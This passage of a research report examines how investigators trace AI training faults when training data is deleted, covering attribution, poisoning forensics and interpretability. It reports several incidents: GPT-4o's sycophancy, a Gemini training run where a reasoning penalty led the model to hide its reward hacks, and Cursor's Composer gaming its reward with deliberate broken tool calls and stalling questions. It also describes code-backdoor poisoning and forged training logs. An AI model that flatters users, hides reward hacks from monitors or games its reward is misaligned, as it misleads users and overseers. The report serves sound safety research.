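A year earlier, OpenAI had caught a more serious fault within days but never fully established its cause. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), results from the usual tests had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version had liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. By Sunday 27 April, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. Staff changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

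OpenAI could restore the earlier version of GPT-4o from its old checkpoint without any training data, but explaining the fault was harder. The company first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its forum. Within days it gave a broader explanation. The update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI now believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment.

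Changes that are harmless on their own can add up in this way. Suppose the main reward favours a candid answer over a flattering one by 0.4, and two changes each push the other way by 0.25. With either change alone, the candid answer still wins by 0.15, so someone who tested them one at a time would approve both. When both are made, the flattering answer wins by 0.1.

To find out which combination of changes was responsible, OpenAI would have to train several versions of the model. With each change either on or off, three changes give 2³ = 8 combinations, and ten give 1,024. A fair comparison would also need the original prompts and ratings, because new ratings would come from people reacting to a different model. The record that led OpenAI to its explanation was a list of what had changed in the update. Such a list takes up almost no space and can be kept after every conversation is deleted,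 but testing the explanation requires the data itself.

### A penalty on the wrong text

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to this reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

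During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The model did not mention about 11.2% of its hacks at the start and about 36.4% at the end. If the 26% increase and these percentages refer to the same hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones fell from 89 to 80. Anyone who tracked only the vocabulary would have reported a large improvement.

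Google needed the model's reasoning and solutions from both early and late in training to see this. It also had a comparable run in which the scoring no longer covered the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning its hacks at a roughly constant rate, which is good evidence that the penalty made it stop mentioning them in the other run.

If Google had deleted all the text, it could have recovered much of the result by giving the first and last checkpoints the same tasks. But its staff would have had little reason to try this without knowing that the penalty covered the reasoning. The run's code and settings record that fact. They contain no personal data, and a developer can keep them indefinitely.

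This kind of mistake seems easy to make. Using a new automated system, OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models during training. It saw no clear loss in how well the reasoning reveals misbehaviour, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The safety organisation Redwood Research reports a similar problem at Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT, or chain of thought, is a model's written reasoning). OpenAI showed Redwood a draft of its findings and changed it in response to the most important criticisms. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood's reviewer welcomed this and argued that companies should have outsiders check whether they have enough evidence for their claims. Those outsiders would need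 records from the run, or at least enough of them to repeat the company's analysis.

### Cursor's two loopholes

The reward hacks at Cursor arose while its Composer model was training on live use, so they are the closest example to training on a data stream that is never kept. When Composer calls a tool to read a file or run a command, it sometimes writes the call incorrectly, so the tool doesn't run. Jackson and colleagues explain that Cursor originally discarded these examples from training. Composer then learned to produce a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail at the task, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward.

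Suppose success scores 1 and failure scores −1. Attempting a task with a 30% chance of success then scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while a broken call scores 0. Each failed attempt leads to an update that makes real attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of all outputs must add up to 1, everything else becomes more likely, including broken calls, and no update makes broken calls less likely again. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

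Cursor filtered out the examples with broken calls before training, so even a complete archive of Composer's training batches would not have contained them. An investigator would have needed the discarded examples, or at least a record of how many there were and why the filter rejected them. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how Cursor noticed this hack.

They are clearer about the second one. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made to users' code, and it could not lose reward for code it did not write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Such questions are often sensible when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. If Cursor had done nothing, the share of responses with an edit would have fallen steeply. Engineers caught the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

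Cursor could have made this discovery with hardly any stored data. One percentage per checkpoint is enough to draw the curve, and engineers can see from the reward code why it slopes downwards. They could have taken examples from that day's traffic, because the model was still behaving this way. But this approach works only if someone chose the right quantity to track beforehand. Cursor had an obvious reason to track how often a coding model edits code, but OpenAI had no reason to track mentions of goblins.

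### Do users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, but argue that it is also harder for a model to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, and nobody is there to object. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get something done. If the reward captures what they want, a model that earns more of it is better by definition, and every attempted hack exposes a problem to fix.

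This argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, and in both of Cursor's own examples the reward failed to do so. Programmers were presumably annoyed by broken tool calls, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the reward did not reflect their annoyance. Cursor credits its monitoring with discovering the problem with clarifying questions and does not mention complaints. If the argument were right, deleting the data would matter less, because users would report most problems while the evidence was fresh.

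The GPT-4o episode partly supports and partly contradicts Cursor's view. Users' ratings probably made the model more sycophantic, and users who tried the update before release preferred it. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who called any use of thumbs-up data risky because he thought nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong. Yet feedback after the full release helped OpenAI recognise the problem within three days. Users can expose a fault they notice and dislike, as long as someone looks at more than the score the model is training on.

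Users are much less help with faults they cannot see. A programmer may accept an edit with a security hole and leave it in place for years. Composer earns reward for edits that last, so it would be rewarded for that edit despite the hole.

Investigators can also experiment on the model itself. *why do models task game* studied models that satisfy the letter of a task while missing its point. It found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's tendency to do so depended on what it believed about oversight, how capable it thought the grader was and whether it could get points for partial success. Such tests need no training data and reveal when a model misbehaves now, but not which part of its training produced the behaviour. On 3 December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* proposed a way to measure which pressures make a trait more common as reinforcement learning proceeds, so developers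 may eventually identify the cause during the run instead of reconstructing it afterwards.

### Tracing poisoned data

In all these cases the developer caused the fault by accident. When an attacker has planted something in the data, investigators also want to know which files caused the fault and who supplied them. *Poison Forensics* (2022), by Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago, describes a method for finding the files. It starts with one input that the model gets wrong because of the attack. The method groups the training examples by their effect on the model's weights, then tests whether the model would still give the wrong answer without each group. If it would, the method sets that group aside. It splits the rest again until only the examples responsible remain. In tests on image and malware classifiers, over 98% of the examples it identified were poisoned, and it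 found about 97% of the poisoned ones.

The method cannot start without the training data, because it groups and removes actual examples in every round. It also works less well outside its original setting. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that it performs worse when the training data are unbalanced.

A newer method, CodeTracer, works on models that complete code. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained such models on 80,000 clean Python files and usually 20 poisoned ones. In one attack, a trigger in the prompt made the model write code that displayed a web page using an unsafe function instead of the safe one. Starting from the bad completion, CodeTracer uses a language model to describe the flaw, leaving out superficial details such as variable names. It then retrieves the 500 training files with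 the most similar code and uses the language model to judge whether each one contains the same flaw.

Across eight attacks and three kinds of vulnerability, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, while Shan's method missed between 17% and 89% in the same tests. CodeTracer also worked with 8 million clean files, and tracing one bad completion cost about 33 cents. After Gao and colleagues removed the files it had identified, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time.

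In one test, CodeTracer flagged almost all of the 20 poisoned files, along with 40 of the 80,000 clean ones. The false alarm rate looks like zero in their results, but about two thirds of the flagged files were clean, so a company that banned every contributor on the list would mostly be banning the wrong people. An attacker could also send in a fake report to get someone else's files removed, so Gao and colleagues recommend that a person review the reports.

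CodeTracer needs the training files, but not the gradients from training, which developers rarely keep. If the developer has deleted the files, staff have only the description of the flaw. They could use it to screen new data for the same attack, but they could not find out where the old attack came from.

The method also assumes that poisoned files resemble the bad output, but they don't always, as the owl-loving models trained on number sequences showed. Attribution methods can sometimes find less obvious links. *Follow the Gradient* compared the updates that insecure code and harmful answers on unrelated subjects would each cause in a model. An insecure example scored higher than a secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model but only 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model, compared with 50% by chance. Investigators would still need the training examples themselves to make this comparison.

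Tracing is easier when a system looks up text in an external store. In *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the RAGForensics method distinguished poisoned texts from clean ones with more than 97.4% accuracy.

A partial archive can give false reassurance. *Delta-Influence* (2024) counts a trace as successful if retraining without the identified examples removes the attack. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that retraining on any undiscovered poisoned examples will restore the attack. Their method removes the attack directly from a trained model when investigators have found only some of the poisoned examples. It reduced the model's average accuracy by 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the best earlier method. This could help a developer who kept some of its data, but the method still needs some examples already identified as poisoned.

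### When the data stay on phones

In federated learning the server never had the text, so investigators look for the device that sent the poisoned updates. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* introduces FLForensics, which starts this search from an input that the released model gets wrong. *UTrace* (2024) addresses a similar problem for groups that train a model together while keeping their data private. According to Gao and colleagues, such methods typically assume that the server stored gradient information during training.

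That assumption fails under secure aggregation, where the server has only the combined update. Investigators may then be able to tell which round of training did the damage, but not which phone in that round was responsible. Even if they identify the phone, they still do not have the text it trained on, so they may not be able to tell whether its owner attacked the model or just types in an unusual way.

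### Which records each step needs

| Step in the investigation | Records it needs | What investigators can do without them |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the behaviour changed | Answers from before and after, or both checkpoints | Rely on complaints and on any counts made at the time |
| Find where it is most common | Live traffic labelled with users' settings | Run the current model under each setting |
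| Find the reward that encouraged it | Rollouts and their scores | Generate and score new rollouts, unless the scores came from users |
| Find behaviour that escaped the reward | Examples discarded before training, or counts of them | Watch for the behaviour in current traffic |
| Check what the scoring could see | Code and settings of the run | Guess from changes in the model's reasoning |
| Separate several simultaneous changes | A list of the changes, with the original data | Name likely causes from the list, without testing them |
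| Trace an attack to particular files | The complete training data and a bad output | Screen new data for the same attack |
| Trace an attack to a device | Each device's separate updates | Narrow it down to a round, if combined updates remain |
| Restore the earlier behaviour | A checkpoint from before the change | Change the model's instructions, or retrain it |

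## What can interpretability researchers no longer explain?

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal calculations to find out how it arrives at its answers. Once an investigation has traced a fault to a model, researchers can be asked how the model produces the bad answer and why training made it work that way. They need the weights and some test inputs to answer the first question. The second question is about the model's history, including its training data.

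### How a model works and how it came to work that way

As a model processes text, each stage of its calculation produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers record these, look for a pattern that accompanies some behaviour, and alter the pattern to see whether the behaviour changes. If a chatbot stops refusing harmful requests when researchers suppress a pattern, that pattern is probably part of how it refuses. Researchers can write the requests themselves, so they don't need the original training data for this.

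Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that most interpretability work describes what a model computes but doesn't explain why it came to compute it. Their examples include neurons that respond to only one class of input, which researchers once saw as natural building blocks for explaining a network. Later studies found that these neurons made models perform worse and were left over from early training. Someone examining only the finished weights could have found the neurons and misjudged their importance.

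Researchers can answer some of these questions without any training data by using checkpoints from different points in a run. Checkpoints showed them, for example, that induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, form abruptly early in training. If an operator deletes its training stream but keeps its checkpoints, researchers can still tell when a change happened, and comparing the checkpoints on either side may reveal what changed. To link the change to particular records, they need training data attribution, which estimates which training examples caused a given behaviour.

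### Influence functions

The most direct way to measure a training example's effect on a model is to remove the example and train the model again. Doing this for every example would take one training run per example. Influence functions, an older statistical tool that Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result without retraining. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive the formula in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability.

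Suppose that training has reached the weights w at which the average loss over all n examples is lowest, so its gradient is zero. Now give one example, z, slightly more importance by adding ε times its loss. The lowest point moves by a small amount Δw, and for small ε

HΔw + ε∇L(w; z) = 0

Here L(w; z) is the loss on z, and H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that records how the slope of the average loss changes as the weights move. Solving for Δw gives −εH⁻¹∇L(w; z). Let f(w) be a number that measures the behaviour under investigation, such as the loss on one particular answer. The influence of z on f, per unit of ε, is then

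−∇f(w)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(w; z)

−∇L(w; z) is the direction in which training on z moves the weights. H⁻¹ corrects for how sharply the loss on the rest of the data rises as the weights move in each direction, and ∇f(w)ᵀ converts the movement into a change in the behaviour.

If we train the one-weight model from earlier, which predicts b as wa, on two records, one with a = 1 and b = 1 and the other with a = 1 and b = 3, the best weight is 2 and H is 1. The second record's gradient is 2 − 3 = −1. If f is the prediction for a = 1, its gradient is 1, so the second record's influence is +1. Removing one of two records corresponds to ε = −½, so the formula gives a new prediction of 1.5, down from 2. Retraining on the first record alone gives 1. The estimate is usually closer when a record is a tiny share of the data.

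H is an average over the whole training set, so nobody can compute it exactly once the data is deleted. An operator could partly avoid this problem by saving an approximation of H first. A common one, K-FAC, replaces each layer's part of H with two much smaller tables. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, these tables contain about 34 million numbers instead of 281 trillion.

The gradient ∇L(w; z) is a harder problem, because computing it requires the example z itself. Researchers can score only the examples they still have. If an operator kept a tenth of its stream and the records responsible for a behaviour were in the other nine tenths, the method would still rank a harmless record first. Researchers can also invent an example and calculate how strongly it would push the model towards the behaviour, but that doesn't tell them whether the stream contained anything like it.

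The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum for a fixed dataset. Large networks rarely reach one, and a model that learns from new data every few hours has no fixed dataset. Researchers can adjust the formula to make it usable anyway, but Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that these adjustments move its result away from the effect of removing the example, which is what people usually want to know.

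### Following the training run

TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, follows the updates that training actually made. An update on example z moves the weights by −η∇L(w; z). To a first approximation, this lowers the loss on a test example z′ by η∇L(w; z) · ∇L(w; z′). In the practical version, researchers add up this quantity over a set of saved checkpoints:

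TracIn(z, z′) = Σ η(t) ∇L(w(t); z) · ∇L(w(t); z′)

A large positive total means that training on z made the model better at z′. If z′ is a bad answer, training on z made that answer more likely.

In the earlier one-weight model, with w at 1 and η at 0.1, the record with a = 2 and b = 3 has a gradient of −2. A test example with a = 1 and b = 2 has a gradient of 1 − 2 = −1. The product of the two gradients is 2, and multiplying it by η gives an estimated fall in the test loss of 0.2. The update raises w to 1.2, and the test loss actually falls by 0.18, from 0.5 to 0.32. If the model meets the same record again when w is 1.4, the gradients are −0.4 and −0.6, which adds 0.024 to the estimate and brings the record's total to 0.224.

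When a model learns from each record only once, each record contributes one term to this sum. An operator that kept all its checkpoints can compute the test example's gradient years later, even for a question nobody had thought of during training, but it can't compute the record's gradient once the record is gone. It could have stored that gradient in compressed form, but a gradient may reveal a good deal about the record.

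### How well attribution works

The most accurate method also depends the most on a complete archive. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the influence function exactly by working backwards through the entire training run. It starts from the final model's answer, loads the weights and the batch for the last step, works out how that batch affected the answer, and then moves to the step before. To test the method, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% portions of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a small Google model, and retrained it. Their predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.97 with the real changes in loss, while the older methods they tested did no better than guessing.

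MAGIC needs the batch from each training step to reach the step before it. If an operator deleted a single batch from the middle of a run, the exact calculation would stop there, and researchers could not score the earlier batches even if they still had them. Investigating each answer also takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, although *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) extends the approach to many answers at once.

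Methods that need less computation give much rougher results. Sindlinger and colleagues tested three of them on small language models. They trained each model twice, once on everything and once without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or supported a particular fact, to find out which abilities came from those sentences. They then checked how many of the ten sentences each method scored highest contained the construction or supported the fact. For phrases such as "there are few cars", the share reached 86%. For reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself", it was at most 30%, while a keyword search reached 100%. For facts it was at most 35%.

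These results are compatible with MAGIC's, because the tests measure different things. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes predicting how a retrained model will behave from finding examples already known to support an answer. A sentence can affect an answer without stating it. In the model trained on Wikipedia, two thirds of the top-scoring sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both.

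Some knowledge may not have come from identifiable sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both names in a fact, and many that mentioned only one. The Wikipedia model's accuracy on these facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Even with a complete archive, researchers may be unable to identify the records behind a particular answer.

Attribution can also measure two different things about the same data. Biderman and colleagues distinguish methods that estimate the average effect of reshuffling the data and retraining from those that estimate how each example affected one particular model. The results differ because examples that come later in training tend to matter more. For a product that learns from live use, the second kind of estimate is usually the relevant one, since the order of the data is part of that model's training history.

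Training data attribution methods can disagree, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their preferred account of the data. Critics can try another method if the data still exist, but not if the developer has published its attribution scores and deleted the data.

### Scoring examples before deletion

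An operator can avoid some of these problems by scoring each record while it still has it. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, do this as part of training. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings by averaging what each player adds to every possible smaller team. Earlier uses of it on training data required researchers to retrain a model on many subsets. Wang and colleagues treat each update as a separate game in which the players are the examples in the batch and the winnings are the fall in loss on a chosen test example. To a first approximation the players' contributions simply add up, and the share of example z is

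η ∇L(w(t); z) · ∇L(w(t); z′)

This is one term of the TracIn sum, calculated at every step instead of at a few checkpoints. A more precise version accounts for the other examples in the batch, so it divides the credit among copies of the same text.

Computing a separate gradient for every example would normally slow training down a great deal. Wang and colleagues avoid this with a shortcut. In a simple layer, an example's gradient consists of every input number multiplied by every error signal coming back from the output. If a and a′ are the lists of inputs for two examples, and g and g′ their error signals, the dot product of the two gradients is

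(a · a′)(g · g′)

With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each gradient would have a million entries, but the right-hand side uses only lists of 1,000 numbers that training has already produced. On GPT-2, a small, early language model, scoring this way added almost no training time. The more precise version took about twice as long as ordinary training.

About 16% of the texts in the Pile, a public text collection, had negative scores, and a model trained without those texts reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. The method also found connections that a keyword search missed. Wang and colleagues wrote new texts on topics similar to that of an article in the training set. On average, the article ranked about 142nd among roughly 320,000 training texts for its contribution to the new texts, but about 20,900th for vocabulary shared with them.

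An operator could score each record's effect on behaviours such as flattery, save the scores with the record's date and source, then delete the record. Suppose the model later starts to flatter users more. If ten records out of a million account for most of the change, investigators should suspect an attack or a fault in the data pipeline. If nearly all the records contributed a little, a more likely explanation is that users in general reward flattery. The dates and sources could help investigators narrow the search further.

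But the scores don't show what was in those ten records or which part of them mattered. Nobody can retrain the model without the records to check. Each score also measures the immediate effect of one update, so it may miss an effect that appears only after later updates.

The biggest limitation is that the operator has to choose the test example before training. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) says this may be impractical in real-time learning, for example. Wang and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints and computing the scores later, but that works only if the training data still exist. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, so it probably would not have scored training records for sycophancy either. It had even less reason to score them for mentions of goblins.

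A broader attribution target would help. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes measuring how data influences a model's internal concepts as well as particular answers. An operator could score records by how much they strengthen the model's representation of agreeing with the user, which would cover many kinds of flattery. But the operator would first have to find that representation, and the usual tool for finding it needs its own data.

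### Sparse autoencoders

Activations are hard to read directly because a single number in the list often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts the list of activations, x, into a much longer list, h, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to reconstruct x:

h = σ(W₁x), x̂ = W₂h

The tables W₁ and W₂ contain the autoencoder's own weights, and σ sets most entries of h to zero. Researchers train the autoencoder to make x̂ close to x while using few non-zero entries. Ideally, each entry of h, called a feature, then corresponds to one recognisable concept, which researchers identify by reading the texts that activate the feature most strongly.

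Researchers have to run a lot of text through the model to train an autoencoder, and the choice of text affects what they find. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) trained two autoencoders on the same small chatbot, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Both had 32,768 features and used 400 million tokens, taken from the Pile for one and from chatbot conversations for the other. They tested how well each could represent the model's "refusal direction", the average difference between its activations for harmful and harmless requests. The Pile autoencoder needed more than 32 features to outperform a single feature from the chat one.

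The autoencoder's training text mattered even more than the model that produced the activations. An autoencoder trained on conversations, with activations from Qwen before its chat training, reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the Pile with activations from the chat model itself. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are too rare in the Pile for the autoencoder to learn a feature for them.

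Later work makes the result seem less clear. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights and found that two autoencoders with 131,000 features shared just 30% of them. Kissane and colleagues had trained one autoencoder per dataset, so chance may account for some of the difference they saw. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) also found, in tests of detecting whether a question can be answered, that the standard way of picking a feature can fail on new kinds of data even when a good feature exists. Failing to find a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

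*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well after much less training than usual, but that finding the same features again becomes more reliable with more data. Even plentiful public text may be a poor choice for training an autoencoder on a model that learns from private conversations. The operator could train one on those conversations before deleting them, but researchers would then need new texts to work out what the features mean.

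Researchers could also train autoencoders on text that the model writes itself. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) tried this in *FaithfulSAE*, partly because many developers don't disclose their training data. On Pythia 2.8B, two autoencoders with different random starts shared 29% of their features when trained on the model's own writing, compared with 13% to 22% when trained on collections of instructions unlike its training data. But in all five models for which the paper also tested ordinary web text, the model's own writing produced slightly less consistent features than the Pile did. A model may also rarely write about the unusual situation an investigator wants to understand.

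### What complete data make possible

A few developers publish all their training data along with the weights. The Allen Institute for AI does this for its OLMo models, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches the data for word-for-word matches with a model's answer. For the largest model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

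The tool is fast because it treats every position in the training text as the start of a passage and sorts these passages alphabetically. Each comparison halves the entries left to search, so finding a phrase in one sorted list of 4.6 trillion entries takes about 42 comparisons. The tool then picks out the longest and most unusual matches and shows the documents they came from. The index stores positions in the text, not the text itself, so it would stop working if an operator deleted the documents.

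In one example, an OLMo model solved a math competition problem, and the tool found one of its calculations, the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, word for word in the training data. An auditor would want to know this before concluding that the model had worked it out itself. But Liu and colleagues caution that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. The tool also misses close copies, because it looks for exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that exact matching worked poorly on longer pieces of code with renamed variables.

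Published data also let researchers correct one another. The team behind Pythia, a family of models with public data and checkpoints, predicted that a model would be more likely to memorise text that appeared late in training. The team's first experiments found no effect of order, but Biderman and colleagues report that other researchers later confirmed the prediction using better methods.

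## How much about the lost data can be recovered from the model itself?

Investigators can try to reconstruct lost training data from the model's weights, but different data can produce the same weights.

Take a model that consists of a single number, w. It starts at 0, and each new record x moves it halfway towards x:

w ← w + 0.5(x − w)

Suppose a model has a single weight, w, that starts at 0 and moves halfway toward each training record. If the records are 2 and then 4, w goes to 1 and then to 2.5. If they are 4 and then 3, w goes to 2 and then to 2.5. The two finished models are identical, so no test of them can show which pair of records was used. Many other pairs also give 2.5, such as 10 and 0, because the final weight is always 0.25 times the first record plus 0.5 times the second.

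A checkpoint saved between the two updates settles the question. If w was 1 after the first update, the first record was 2, and the second must have been 4 to move w to 2.5. This works because each update used a single record. If an update averages a batch of two, we can recover only the average from the checkpoints, so we can't distinguish a batch of 1 and 3 from a batch of 2 and 2.

Real models have far more room for traces of their data. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* that a model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes, while the data used to fine-tune it may take up less than one gigabyte. The weights could in principle hold a great deal of information about such a small dataset, but that doesn't mean anyone knows how to extract it.

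### Forged training histories

Different data can lead to the same model, and a company could exploit this. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) considers a company that has to show it removed someone's record from a model. The honest way is to retrain the model without the record. A verifier could then ask for a log of the new run's checkpoints, batches and settings, and recompute each step to check that the batch leads from one checkpoint to the next.

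Thudi and colleagues showed that the company could instead keep the old model and edit the old log. For each batch that contains the record, the company searches for a batch of other examples with almost the same average gradient and substitutes it in the log. The checkpoints don't change, but the log now describes a run that never used the record. The researchers concluded that a series of checkpoints cannot by itself prove that a model was not trained on particular data.

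The replacement batches don't match exactly, so the trick depends on how much error the verifier accepts. Even an honest recomputation is slightly off, because computers round numbers as they add them and the order of the additions can vary between runs. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured this normal error and found that the errors from existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger. A verifier who accepts only normal error would catch those forgeries.

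Better forgeries may be possible. For simple networks, infinitely many batches can have exactly the same gradient, but most contain impossible values, such as a pixel brightness outside the range 0 to 255. Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding a valid batch may be computationally infeasible. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) argues that only a vanishingly small share of possible batches can forge a given update.

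These findings help a verifier whose log includes the batches, but they help little once the operator has deleted them, because the verifier then has nothing to recompute. If the operator says the deleted data contained no medical records, its checkpoints alone can't prove that claim.

### Finding text with the same effect

Morris and colleagues set themselves a more modest goal than recovering the original data. Their method, SELECT, searches a pool of public text for passages that would have changed the model in a similar way. It needs the weights from before and after training, w_old and w_new. For each passage x, it calculates how well the update from that passage would line up with the change that actually took place:

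−∇L(w_old; x) · (w_new − w_old)

Taking the highest-scoring passages works badly because they tend to be near-copies of one another. SELECT therefore adds passages one at a time, taking into account those it has already chosen. It also repeats the calculation at points on a straight line between the old and new weights, which it uses in place of the missing checkpoints.

In the main test, a version of GPT-2 had learned to sort news articles into four topics from 10,000 examples in a dataset called AG News. SELECT chose 1,000 passages from a pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, which the trained model had labelled by topic. A fresh copy of GPT-2 trained on these passages sorted 80% of news articles correctly, compared with 65% when trained on randomly chosen passages and 88% when trained on the real articles. The method did less well on other tasks. When the task was to sort factual articles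 into 14 categories, accuracy was 60%, compared with 40% for random passages and 88% for the real data. On film reviews, accuracy was 64%, compared with 55% for random passages and 81% for the real data.

Morris and colleagues also tried SELECT on Llama models trained on general web text, measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For the model with 3 billion weights, SELECT's passages brought perplexity down to 2.3, compared with 3.3 for random passages and 2.0 for the real data. For the model with 1 billion weights, SELECT reached 2.61, barely better than the 2.63 from a much simpler method, choosing the passages that were easiest to predict.

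The passages that SELECT finds are substitutes that don't look much like the original training data. On one measure of the distance between sets of texts, its choices for the news task scored 1.07, compared with 1.11 for random passages and about 0.69 for real samples of the training data. An auditor looking for illegal material in a deleted stream could not use such substitutes as evidence, because a harmless passage may move the weights in much the same direction as an illegal one.

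The pool also has to contain suitable data. When Morris and colleagues used a pool of film reviews for the news task, accuracy fell to 36%. If a product was trained on private code or conversations, there may be no similar public data. SELECT did better when the pool contained some of the real training data, so it could help an investigator who already suspects that a particular collection was used.

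### Estimating the mixture

Auditors who want to know whom the data left out may need only the proportions of each group. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of a model's fine-tuning data came from each of several known domains. The method uses labelled examples from every domain and 15 evenly spaced points on the line between the model's weights before and after fine-tuning. At each point, it measures how far training on each example would move the model towards its final weights, then averages the results by domain. A small neural network, trained on other models whose mixtures are known, converts these averages into proportions.

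Across four datasets, the average error in the estimated domain shares was 0.046 for BERT, an older language model, and 0.104 for GPT-2, compared with 0.154 for assuming equal shares. An error of 0.046 means that an estimate was typically about 5 percentage points too high or too low. The advantage over assuming equal shares was small when there were many domains. For GPT-2 and questions on ten subjects, the error was 0.063, compared with 0.069 for assuming equal shares.

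WARP also did better with points on the straight line than with real checkpoints from the training run. Huang and colleagues attribute this to noise in the real path, where each step depends on the particular batch. So more checkpoints do not improve every method, even though a checkpoint was decisive in the one-number example.

The tests favoured WARP in some ways. The domains were categories from ordinary classification datasets, such as review ratings. A model that saw mostly five-star reviews probably also became more likely to answer "five stars", which would make the mixture easier to detect than, say, the share of Portuguese speakers among a chatbot's users. Huang and colleagues could also draw fresh examples from the same source as the training data, which an auditor can't do once a private stream is gone. The estimated shares always add up to 100%, so if an auditor leaves a domain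 off the list, WARP attributes its influence to the others.

### Testing for one particular record

Sometimes an investigator already has a record, perhaps because its author kept a copy, and wants to know whether a model trained on it. Tests for this are called membership inference. A common test compares how well the model predicts the record before and after training. A large improvement suggests the record was in the data, but the model may instead have trained on similar records.

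Huang and colleagues compared WARP with a test of this kind, which they used to estimate the mixture by adding up the apparent members in each domain. They set the threshold to the value that gave the most accurate detection, which an auditor without the data could not do. The average error was 0.063 for BERT but 0.141 for GPT-2, hardly better than assuming equal shares. These errors are for domain totals, so they are little evidence of how often the test was right about a single record.

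In 2024, Duan and colleagues tested several methods for telling whether a particular text was in a large language model's training data, and found that most did little better than guessing. One reason was that the models had seen each text only about once, as a model learning from a live stream also would.

Even a fairly good test produces many false positives when the model trained on few of the records being tested. Suppose a test detects 80% of the records a model trained on and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If an investigator runs it on 100,000 records, of which the model trained on 100, it will flag 80 of those and 4,995 others. The model would have trained on fewer than one in 60 of the flagged records. The test is more useful when there is other evidence about a particular record, such as a log showing that its author had agreed to training that week.

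An operator could also dispute a correct result by forging a training log that omits the record. Suliman and colleagues note that such a log would seem to refute the accusation if the verifier accepted it.

### Comparing the model before and after

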